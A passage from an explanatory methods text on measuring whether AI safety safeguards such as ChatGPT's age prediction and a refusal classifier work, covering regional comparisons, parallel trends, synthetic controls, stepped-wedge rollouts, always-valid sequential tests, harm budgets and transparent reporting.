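Suppose one of the eight equal regions described earlier starts late. In the permutation test, the analyst treats each region in turn as the late one. Even if the region that actually started late shows the largest gap, the p-value is 1 in 8, or 0.125. Reaching 0.05 would take 20 regions. The calculation also assumes that each region was equally likely to be late, but the EU was not chosen at random.

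The size of ordinary fluctuations is just as discouraging. If temporary differences between regions have the same variance as in the running example, 150, then comparing one fortnight before the launch with one after it gives

standard error = √(2 × 150 × (1 + 1/7)) = 18.5 per 100,000

even with unlimited traffic. A halving of harm, from 60 to 30, is only 1.6 standard errors. Adding fortnights helps if the differences come and go, but a change that lasts, such as a new school policy across Europe, never averages out.

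The best available check is again to try imaginary launch dates on past data. OpenAI could calculate how far the EU drifted from everywhere else in the three months after each date. If gaps of 100 were common, a gap of 100 after January would be weak evidence that the launch caused it.

OpenAI can probably make a better comparison within each region. If the prediction model gives each account a score and the safeguards apply above a cut-off, accounts just above and just below it should be almost alike, and there are many of them in the same country in the same week. Comparing them measures the effect only on borderline accounts, which probably include many adults, but it does not require European and American teenagers to change in the same way.

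### Parallel trends

Comparing changes in two regions depends on an assumption called *parallel trends*. It means that without the safeguard, the average outcome would have changed by the same amount in both. In the notation used earlier, with ∞ for a region that never gets the safeguard,

average change in Y(∞) in early regions = average change in Y(∞) in late regions

The regions can have different rates, as long as the difference would have stayed the same.

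Nobody can check directly whether the regions would have moved together without the launch, because Y(∞), the outcome without the launch, can't be observed in the early regions after they launch. An analyst can usefully check whether the regions moved together beforehand, but a year of similar movement does not rule out a European scandal in the month of the launch. Randomising the launch dates gives a much stronger basis for comparison, because it makes the groups alike on average in everything that existed before the dates were drawn, including how they would react to a scandal.

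Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale. Suppose the early region has 60 harmful completions per 100,000 conversations and the late region has 30, and a worldwide news story raises both rates by 20%, to 72 and 36. The relative changes are equal but the absolute changes are 12 and 6, so an analyst who compares absolute changes would conclude that the safeguard added 6 harmful completions per 100,000 conversations. With random timing, the early and late groups would have started at about the same rate and the problem would be small.

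Several product changes could break the assumption for age prediction. In February, according to its release notes, OpenAI began testing advertisements with some adults in the United States, but not with accounts it predicted were under 18. If advertisements change how people use ChatGPT, they change the adult comparison group only in the United States, and the triple-difference estimate is wrong. Other features, including a health section in January and a file library in March, also reached the EU later than some other places. New default models, such as GPT-5.3 Instant in March, went to everyone, so they don't bias the comparison if they have the same effect everywhere.

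The regions that regulate first are often those where something has gone wrong. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, notes that OpenAI faced seven lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025. Cases like these can lead both to new rules and to heavy news coverage, which changes how people use the product. Suppose a scandal raises a state's rate of harmful completions from 60 to 90, the legislature passes a law in response, and the rate returns to 60 as interest fades. A comparison with states that stayed at 60 throughout would attribute the drop of 30 to the law, even if the law had no effect.

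Companies also act before they have to. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that on 31 August the EU designated ChatGPT under its Digital Services Act. OpenAI got four months to comply with duties that include assessing and reducing risks to users' well-being. If it improves its safeguards in October and an analyst dates the treatment from the end of December, the improvement becomes part of the baseline. If the safeguards cut harmful completions from 60 to 45 in October and to 30 in January, they would appear to prevent 15 instead of 30. The analyst could date the treatment from the designation, but the estimate would then mix months of partial and full compliance.

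Finally, safeguards launch in groups. ChatGPT for Teens added homework reminders, hours when a study mode is on by default, warnings about uploading private images, and alerts to parents about eating disorders. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that the chatbot would also stop using romantic language or calling itself a friend, and that the release would finish within two weeks. If age prediction reached the EU in the same two weeks, a European before-and-after comparison would measure the combined effect of age prediction and these safeguards. OpenAI may also have loosened restrictions for verified adults. Republic World's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction to Flag Under‑18 ChatGPT Accounts* reports that an OpenAI executive expected an "adult mode" in the first quarter of 2026.

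### Building a comparison region from several others

If no single region moves in parallel with the launch region, a weighted average of several regions might. A *synthetic control* is such an average, built from regions without the safeguard. The analyst chooses the weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1, to match the launch region as closely as possible before the launch. The estimated effect is the difference between the launch region and the synthetic control after the launch.

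In this invented example, region B reacts to news stories four times as strongly as region A, and the launch region is somewhere in between.

| Harmful completions per 100,000 | At first | After one news story | After a second story and the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Region B | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Two-thirds A, one-third B | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Launch region | 60 | 70 | 50 |

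The mixture gives an effect of 50 − 80 = −30. Comparing the launch region's last change with the simple average change in A and B would instead give −32.5, because that average is too sensitive to news.

A match over two periods is weak evidence, because some mixture of regions will often fit two numbers by luck. It would be much better evidence if it held for two years that included several scandals and school holidays. Even then, the weights have to remain correct after the launch, and no region in the mixture can have the safeguard or be affected by spillover from it. The method is also awkward for age prediction, because the EU was the only region without the safeguard, which left no others to mix with it.

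### Writing down the trial that nobody ran

Analysts of regional launches have many choices, including which regions to compare, which date to use and how long to follow the outcome. Lu, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026), in *Emulating Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials to Evaluate Health Policies and Interventions*, propose a way to constrain these choices. The analyst first describes the randomised stepped-wedge trial that would have answered the question, then matches each part of it to the available data. This approach, *target trial emulation*, is already common in medical research on individual patients.

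Earlier proposals for evaluating policies treated each adoption date as a small two-arm trial with its own starting point. Lu and colleagues instead put every region on one calendar, as in the launch grid, so that the analyst can see how much information there is about period effects.

As an exercise, the table applies the eight components to two US state laws on companion chatbots, which are systems designed to act like a friend or partner. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026. Both require a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. New York also requires regular reminders that the user is not talking to a person, while California requires regular reminders, including suggestions to take a break, for users known to be minors.

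| Component | The trial one would want | What the two laws provide |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Many states with similar chatbot use and no related law | Two large early states and a changing set of others |
| Treatment | One fixed set of safeguards | Two laws with different reminders |
| Assignment | A lottery for start dates | Votes in two legislatures |
| Follow-up | Months of data before, between and after the start dates | Eight weeks in which only New York's law applied |
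| Outcome | Share of suicidal users who get suitable help | Company logs, or public data such as calls to crisis lines |
| Effect to estimate | Average over a stated time in all states | Average in New York and California only |
| Assumptions | No anticipation or spillover | The same, plus parallel trends |
| Analysis | A stepped-wedge model chosen in advance | Comparison with states not yet treated, and tests with false dates |

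A company may find it simpler to adopt one procedure for the whole country than to run a separate product in New York. Users in Ohio would then get the safeguard on the same day, and comparing states would show no effect even if the law had caused a large improvement everywhere. OpenAI's update to ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025, which widened access to crisis hotlines and added break reminders, was not limited to New York. An analyst would have to establish what each company switched on, where and when, rather than rely on the dates in the statutes.

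The law's effect is also hard to detect in public data, because most people in a state do not use companion chatbots. If one resident in 50 uses them, and these users call crisis lines as often as other residents, a 20% drop in their calls would lower the state's total by 0.4%, which is too small for almost any study to detect.

Lu and colleagues describe the same problem in one of their examples. Several states required their employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, and an earlier study looked for effects on vaccination across each state's whole population. Most residents were not state employees, the mandates differed in timing and enforcement, and the follow-up into the next season was much longer than the gaps between start dates. They conclude that the data are not well suited to the question. The companion laws look at least as poorly suited to this kind of analysis.

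Their other example is more promising. Twenty states held lotteries in 2021 for people who got a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, and announced them on different dates. Lu and colleagues calculate the power to detect a rise of 0.33 percentage points a week in the share of adults getting a first dose.

| States in the comparison | Power |
|---|---|
| The whole Midwest | 78% |
| Lottery states and four closely matched states without one | 61% |
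| Lottery states only | 38% |

Using the closely matched states makes parallel trends more believable but lowers power by 17 percentage points. The power figures come from formulas for randomised trials, so they are only a rough guide for a study without random dates. They are still well worth calculating before collecting data, because a company planning a study of four countries might learn that it had little chance of detecting an effect.

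### What happened when states required age checks on adult websites

Laws that require adult websites to check visitors' ages are the closest parallel with measured results. Louisiana's law took effect in January 2023, and other states followed at different times. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, compared Google searches in these states with those in synthetic controls. They preregistered the analysis and repeated it with many specifications.

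| Searches for | Change three months after the laws |
|---|---|
| Pornhub, the largest site that complied | −51% |
| The largest site that did not comply | +48.1% |
| VPNs, which disguise a user's location | +23.6% |

Much of the fall in searches for the compliant site was movement to a site without age checks, so an analyst who counted only those searches would have overstated the effect. The percentages cannot be added up to show how much of the fall this explains, because each has a different starting level. Lang and colleagues think total viewing probably fell.

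These results are stronger evidence than the EU gap could provide, because many states changed on different dates. However, they measure searches rather than visits, and the search data don't include whether the person was a minor or an adult. Pornhub also complied in many states by blocking everyone there, so part of the 51% fall came from closing a site rather than checking ages. Someone in Texas who uses a VPN may also appear to be searching from Colorado. That lowers the count in the state with the law and can raise it in a comparison state, so the fall may look larger than it was.

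The main lesson for AI products is that many users may switch to a rival when it is free and easy to reach. A company that measures only its own product will miss this switching, just as counting only searches for Pornhub would miss people moving to other sites.

The numbers do not carry over to age prediction, which probably gives users less reason to leave. An age check stops every visitor, including adults who dislike showing identification, while age prediction leaves most adults alone and lets teenagers keep using the product. Someone who only wants help with homework may never notice the restrictions.

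AI companies also have better data. They can assign each account to the region where it was active before the launch and keep it there, so a user who later switches on a VPN still counts towards the original region. They can read what the model answered instead of inferring behaviour from searches. But they lack a long series of start dates. Adult-site laws provided one because many states acted separately, while an AI company often makes one decision for a continent.

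### Telling a usable comparison from a coincidence

A reader who meets a claim that a safeguard worked in one region can look for the following signs.

| Sign | A usable comparison | ChatGPT's age prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Start dates | Several regions, each with a published date | January for most of the world, no published date for the EU |
| Reason for the order | Unrelated to harm, such as the time needed for translation | Regional requirements |
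| Earlier trends | Regions moved together through past shocks | No published rates |
| Other changes | None limited to one region in the same weeks | Advertisements in the US, and features that reached the EU later |
| People the safeguard does not touch | No change among them | Adults could serve, but the advertisements affected some of them |
| False dates and regions | Gaps much smaller than the real one | No published test |
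| Ways round the safeguard | The study counts VPNs and rival products | No published figures |

Several separate start dates are the most valuable of these, because a coincidence would have to happen more than once to produce the same pattern. Suppose a region's rate of harm falls by a third relative to other regions in one fortnight out of ten, for no identifiable reason. A fall of that size after a single launch is then weak evidence that the mitigation worked. If three regions start in March, June and October and each shows such a fall in its first fortnight, the chance of all three happening by coincidence is about one in a thousand. This assumes that the regions' fluctuations are unrelated and that nobody chose the dates because a fall was already expected.

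## Fixing the plan, watching the rollout and reporting it

A company that has settled its clusters, outcome and analysis can still bias the result during the launch. It can redraw an awkward schedule, change the grader, or end the study when the results happen to look good. This can happen without bad faith, because each step can look reasonable to people who have seen the early results. The company can prevent most of this bias by writing down its choices before the first wave.

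### What to write down before the first wave

| Item | In the 42-group launch | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Start dates and the draw | The 42 clusters, the sets of six, the program, and the public lottery that will supply the seed | Someone redraws until the schedule suits them |
| Outcome and grader | The definition of a harmful completion, one grader version with fixed instructions, and the sampling rates | A stricter or more lenient grader arrives halfway and changes the size of the effect |
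| Main estimate | The average effect over ten weeks, from comparisons with waiting clusters | The company picks the most flattering of several averages |
| Model updates | Routine changes reach every cluster on the first day of a period, and engineers log urgent repairs | An update follows the classifier's schedule and distorts its effect |
| Looks at the data | Who sees which results, on which dates, and with which test | Repeated testing produces a false alarm |
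| Stopping, pausing and speeding up | The number that triggers each, and who acts on it | Managers invent a rule to fit the results |
| Decision | What the company will do for each range of results | The company gathers evidence and then does what it had always intended |

The plan needs to describe the main estimate in the most detail, because the result can depend on the choice of analysis. In the comparison of methods, four analyses of the same launch of the fading classifier gave effects from −14.0 to −31.2. The best weight β for a cluster's past depends on the data, so the plan can't give its value in advance, but it can give the rule for calculating it, ideally as a program that the company has already run on old logs.

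Publishing the whole plan before the launch would tell attackers which accounts will stay unprotected longest. The company can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan file, a short string that would be different if even one character of the file were changed. When the company releases the plan after the last wave, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one.

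The launch will probably depart from the plan. Taylor, McLellan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 84 medical trials and found that in 62 of them, researchers reported problems connected with the stepped-wedge design (*Reported problems and responses during the conduct of stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials*). In 18 trials, some clusters started earlier or later than planned. In another, an update to the device under test made the treatment inconsistent. Researchers in only 24 trials described how they had responded to any of their problems.

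A software company can keep to its rollout dates more easily than a hospital, but a large customer may still negotiate a delay. The main analysis should use the dates the lottery assigned. If one of the seven clusters in a wave starts a fortnight late, the wave's estimated effect in that fortnight falls from 30 to about 26. Dropping the late cluster would avoid this, but customers who ask for delays may well be those with the most borderline requests, and the remaining six would no longer be a random sample.

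### Checking the results after every wave

An ordinary test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the company runs it once. Repeated testing raises the rate because the estimate fluctuates by chance, and each test is another opportunity for it to cross the significance threshold. Suppose the company tests a useless classifier after each of periods 2 to 6 and stops at the first significant result. If every period adds the same amount of independent data, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. With daily tests for twelve weeks, it is about 36%.

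*Always Valid Inference* (2015) calls ordinary p-values "wholly unreliable" under continuous monitoring and defines an "always-valid" p-value to replace them. If there is no effect, this p-value has at most a 5% chance of *ever* falling below 0.05, so people can check the results as often as they like and stop when they like. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes how Adobe built a method of this kind into the service its customers use for experiments.

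*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops tests of this kind for counts, which is the form that benign refusals take. A simple version compares two possible rates:

Λ = (λ₁ ÷ λ₀)ˣ × e^(−(λ₁ − λ₀)n)

Here x and n are the numbers of benign refusals and conversations so far, with n in units of 100,000. λ₀ is the highest refusal rate the company will accept, and λ₁ is a higher rate it wants to detect. Λ is how many times more probable the count of refusals is under λ₁ than under λ₀. The company raises the alarm when Λ reaches 20.

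With a limit of 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the company watches. If the true rate is λ₀, Λ behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games, so the fortune stays at £1 on average. If the gambler had more than a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching £20, they could stop there and average more than £1, which is impossible in a fair game.

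In the running example, the company forecasts 50 benign refusals per 100,000 conversations, so it sets λ₀ to 50 and λ₁ to 60. The first wave has about 50,000 conversations a day. The classifier should block about 40 of them, 25 benign and 15 harmful, few enough for staff to read them all the same day.

| Days since the first wave started | Benign refusals expected at a rate of 50 | Alarm with an ordinary one-sided test | Alarm with the always-valid test |
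|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 34 | 44 |
| 2 | 50 | 63 | 72 |
| 7 | 175 | 198 | 209 |
| 14 | 350 | 382 | 401 |

The ordinary limits are lower, but each is valid only if the company chose that day in advance and checks the results on no other day. If the true rate is 60, the always-valid test needs about 330,000 conversations on average to detect the problem, which takes a little under a week. An ordinary test with a single look needs about as many for an 80% chance of detection. If the classifier has a serious fault and blocks 2,500 harmless requests per 100,000, the always-valid test detects it within half an hour.

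The formula assumes that refusals are independent, which fails if one user rephrases a request ten times. The company can address this by counting only each account's first benign refusal in a period, as long as it calculates the forecast the same way. The alarm also covers only the clusters that already have the classifier, so a wave with many biology laboratories could set it off even if the average over all 42 clusters would be acceptable.

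The estimate of harm prevented is harder to monitor because it depends on differences between only 42 clusters. *Analysis of Large Scale Web Experiments Using Sequences of Estimators* (2017) shows how to build a sequential test from many common estimators if an estimate of the standard error is available, but that estimate is unreliable with so few units. The company therefore uses a cruder but safer method, running the permutation test after each of periods 2 to 6 and requiring a p-value below 1% each time. Each of the five tests has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. With this stricter threshold, an effect must be about 2.6 standard errors from zero to count, instead of about 2 for a single test at the 5% level.

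### Schedules that adapt to the data

A company may want to use early results to change the number of clusters that start next. It can keep some of the protection of randomisation by drawing a random order for all 42 clusters in advance and using the results only to decide how far down the list to go.

Even then, stopping because the classifier looks good exaggerates its effect. Suppose it actually prevents 10 harmful completions per 100,000 conversations. After period 2 the standard error is about 8.5, so the estimate can pass an ordinary significance test only if chance raises it to 17 or more. Any company that stops then with a significant reduction in harm will report an effect at least two-thirds too large.

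Xiong and colleagues avoid this by stopping when the estimate is *precise* enough, whatever its value. Their Precision-Guided Adaptive Experiment ends when

(number of clusters × information per cluster so far) ÷ σ² ≥ target

where information and σ², the noise in one cluster-period, have the same meaning as in the calculations for fixed schedules. The left side is 1 divided by the variance of the estimated effect. With six equal waves, full grading and a constant effect, the launch reaches the following precision.

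| Last period in the data | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error, per 100,000 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

A company that accepts a standard error of 5 could stop after period 4. But σ² is unknown at the start, and using the same data to estimate it, choose the schedule and test the effect could invalidate the test. The algorithm therefore splits the units into three groups. The first, a small one, follows the original schedule throughout. After each period, the algorithm uses this group's data to estimate σ² and forecast how long the study must last, then chooses how many units in the other two groups start the mitigation next to suit that length. It uses a separate estimate of σ² from one of those two groups to decide when to stop, and another from the remaining group to calculate the final confidence interval. It estimates the effect from all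 three groups.

In simulations with flu records from 50 metropolitan areas, the algorithm stopped before the halfway point when the maximum duration was 14 months or more. Its squared error was over 20% lower than that of the original schedule stopped at the same time.

The method suits the 42-group launch less well. If eight clusters form the small group, the estimate of σ² from their data after three periods will typically be off by about 40%. The proof also requires noise that is symmetric around zero, but weighted samples of rare harms are far from symmetric, since a single conversation can add 95 to a cluster's rate. Xiong and colleagues note that an experimenter with plenty of historical data can estimate σ² beforehand and run a fixed schedule of the right length. Most AI companies have such data, so they should usually do this.

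### Limiting the harm at each step

Other adaptive methods are designed to limit the damage if the new feature is harmful. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) compares a fixed timetable with two rules that respond to the data. The risk-based rule led to the earliest final decision on average, whether or not the feature was harmful.

Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, give such a rule an explicit budget. The company states the total harm it will accept from the launch, and the largest chance it will accept of exceeding that total. It then divides this chance among the steps. With 5% spread evenly over six steps, each step may use 1 − 0.95^(1/6), or 0.85%. At every step the algorithm treats as many users as the remaining budget allows, up to half of them. When uncertainty about the rate of harm is much larger than chance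 variation in the counts, the rule is roughly

harm so far + m × (forecast + q × uncertainty) ≤ budget

where m is the number of clusters to treat, and q is 2.39 for a tolerance of 0.85%.

Suppose the hypothetical company will accept 10,000 benign refusals. It forecasts 50 per cluster in each period, but because it has never tried the classifier on live traffic, it puts the standard deviation of that forecast at 400. The cautious figure for one cluster is 50 + 2.39 × 400, or about 1,000, so the first wave can have nine clusters. If each of them has about 50 refusals, very little uncertainty remains and the company can expand to 21 clusters in the next period.

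This calculation covers only one period, because under this method the number of treated users can fall again at the next step. With an irreversible launch, clusters that start in period 2 keep producing benign refusals until period 7. The budget then has to cover six periods per cluster, so only one cluster can start. A company that commits in advance to switching off a faulty classifier can therefore start nine times as many clusters as one that rules this out. Keeping launches permanent is useful for the experiment, but the plan should allow an exception for faults.

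In four kinds of simulation with a 5% tolerance, the budget ran out in about 1.2% of runs. The method forecasts each step from earlier ones, so it failed in a fifth kind of simulation, where the feature became more harmful at every step. A refusal classifier could become steadily more harmful in this way if engineers tighten it each time somebody finds a jailbreak. Li and colleagues suggest saving part of the budget for later steps when the effect has not settled. They also tested the method on summary data from a six-stage release at LinkedIn, and with a suitable budget it gave roughly the schedule that LinkedIn's staff had chosen by judgement.

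### When the early waves show that the classifier works

After period 3 in the running example, 14 clusters have the classifier and 28 are waiting. If the classifier prevents 30 harmful completions per 100,000 conversations and the company grades everything, the estimate is more than five standard errors from zero. That leaves no real doubt that the classifier reduces harm, and every further fortnight of waiting leaves people in the 28 clusters exposed to a danger the company knows how to reduce.

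The medical guideline for reporting these trials, an extension of the standard CONSORT checklist for randomised trials, is less strict about early stopping. Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues (2018) explain in *Reporting of stepped wedge cluster randomised trials* that if a treatment is already reaching clusters as fast as possible, proof that it works does not bring it to the rest any sooner. That reasoning doesn't apply to a company that can protect the remaining 28 clusters in an hour.

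Suppose it does so on the first day of period 4.

| | Planned schedule | Everyone starts by period 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra harmful completions from waiting | 3,150 | 1,890 |
| Comparisons with waiting clusters | 15 | 3 |
| Longest use with a comparison group | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Standard error if the effect is constant, per 100,000 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Smallest fall it can detect with 80% power | 8 | 15 |

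The company prevents 1,260 harmful completions but gives up its main estimate. In the gentler fade, it would estimate an effect of about 28.5 from the first two fortnights of use and have no comparison group to show the later decline to 18. If it retunes the classifier in period 5, it cannot measure the effect of the retuning either.

As a compromise, the company could keep four clusters waiting through period 6, which would allow 360 more harmful completions. In period 6 it could compare them with the first wave, which would then be in its fifth fortnight of using the classifier. The standard error would be about 12, so the company could notice if a classifier that had prevented 30 harmful completions stopped working, but could not distinguish 30 from 18.

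Whether to complete the launch early depends on which decisions data from the missing weeks could change. If the company would keep the classifier even with an effect of 18, the fade affects only when to retrain it, and learning that is not worth allowing 1,260 harmful completions. The company should finish the launch and look for fading in other ways, for example by testing known jailbreaks every week. If a strict classifier blocks 2,500 harmless requests, an effect of 18 might not justify keeping it, so the missing weeks could change whether the company does. In either case, the company should set the rule for completing early before it sees any data. A sensible rule is to complete the launch if the permutation test after period 3 gives a p-value below 1% and benign refusals are below their limit.

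Completing the rollout early requires fast grading. With 2,000 labels per cluster-period, the standard error after period 3 is about 11, so the 1% test would detect a halving of harm only a little more than half the time.

### What a report has to contain

Hemming and colleagues list 26 items for a published stepped-wedge trial. The table adapts those most relevant to an AI product.

| CONSORT item | What an AI company should report |
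|---|---|
| Diagram of the design | The launch grid, with planned and actual start times for each cluster |
| Treatment and control | Versions of the classifier, main model, fallback model and system prompt in each period, for both groups |
| Changes after the start | Every update, repair and exception, with its date, the clusters affected and the reason |
| Outcomes | The grader's version, and its sensitivity and false-alarm rate in each group, with the number of human labels behind them |
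| Random draw | The program, sets and seed, and who knew the dates beforehand |
| Interim looks | The date of each look, who saw the results, and what they changed |
| Numbers in each sequence | Accounts, conversations and labels in each cluster-period, with reasons for any gaps |
| Trends over time | Rates of harm and benign refusals for each wave in each period |
| Ethics review | Who approved the delay, and what users knew about it |

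A report that gives only an overall percentage would omit nearly all of this. Hemming and colleagues' template leaves the raw averages with and without the treatment out of the abstract, because readers may mistake the difference between them for the treatment's effect.

Reports often omit who knew the dates in advance. *Applications and implementation considerations for stepped-wedge designs in sub-Saharan Africa* examined 85 study reports, of which 81 included a diagram but only 47 reported whether the schedule had been concealed. In an Indian trial that Hemming and colleagues cite, local staff learned only which village came next. An AI company can likewise tell its support and sales teams about one wave at a time, so that they have less opportunity to warn customers or bargain over dates.

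Readers can spot selective omissions more easily when a report gives numbers for each cluster-period. *The quality of reporting in cluster randomised crossover trials* recommends stating how many clusters contribute to all periods and how many to only some, with reasons. If the analysis includes 290 of the 294 cluster-periods, readers should learn whether the missing four had a logging failure or a spike in harm.

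### Public data and private access

The company can publish most of this without exposing anyone. It could release a file with 294 rows and no conversations. Each row would give a cluster's random label, its period, start date and set, and its rates of harm and benign refusals. With that file and the program for the draw, an outsider could recalculate the main estimate and rerun the permutation test. If one well-known customer dominates a cluster, readers might recognise that customer from the cluster's traffic, so the company should round the volumes or leave such customers out of the launch.

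Every group has the classifier by period 7, so publishing the file then is safer than publishing it during the launch, when attackers could use it to find groups that still lack the classifier. The company should still withhold the classifier's threshold, the wording of successful jailbreaks, and detailed breakdowns by topic, since attackers could use a table of the subjects on which the classifier fails most often to decide where to start. It can publish the harm rate for broad categories and give the finer figures to an evaluator.

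Published rates let outsiders check the arithmetic but not whether the rates are true. An independent evaluator inside the company would need at least

- the original plan, and a record of every analysis that anyone ran;
- server logs showing which version each account actually received, and when;
- the list of accounts and conversations that the company excluded;
- the schedules of other experiments and updates that ran at the same time;
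- a sample of conversations that the evaluator draws, including some that the grader labelled harmless.

Reading 300 flagged conversations from each group is enough to catch the worst measurement error described earlier. If the grader makes the same errors in both groups, about 52% of the conversations it flags in waiting clusters are truly harmful, compared with 35% in clusters with the classifier. If the classifier also cuts false alarms from 50 to 20 per 100,000, the share in clusters with the classifier is 57% instead. With 300 conversations per group, the evaluator can estimate each share to within about six percentage points, which easily distinguishes 35% from 57%. Finding harm that the grader missed takes far more reading, because only about one unflagged conversation in 1,000 is harmful in the high-risk band of a waiting cluster.

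The evaluator can read the conversations on the company's systems, with names removed and no copies taken. The company can reasonably check the evaluator's report for details that would help attackers, but the two should agree before the launch that the company cannot remove the estimate or the list of departures from the plan.
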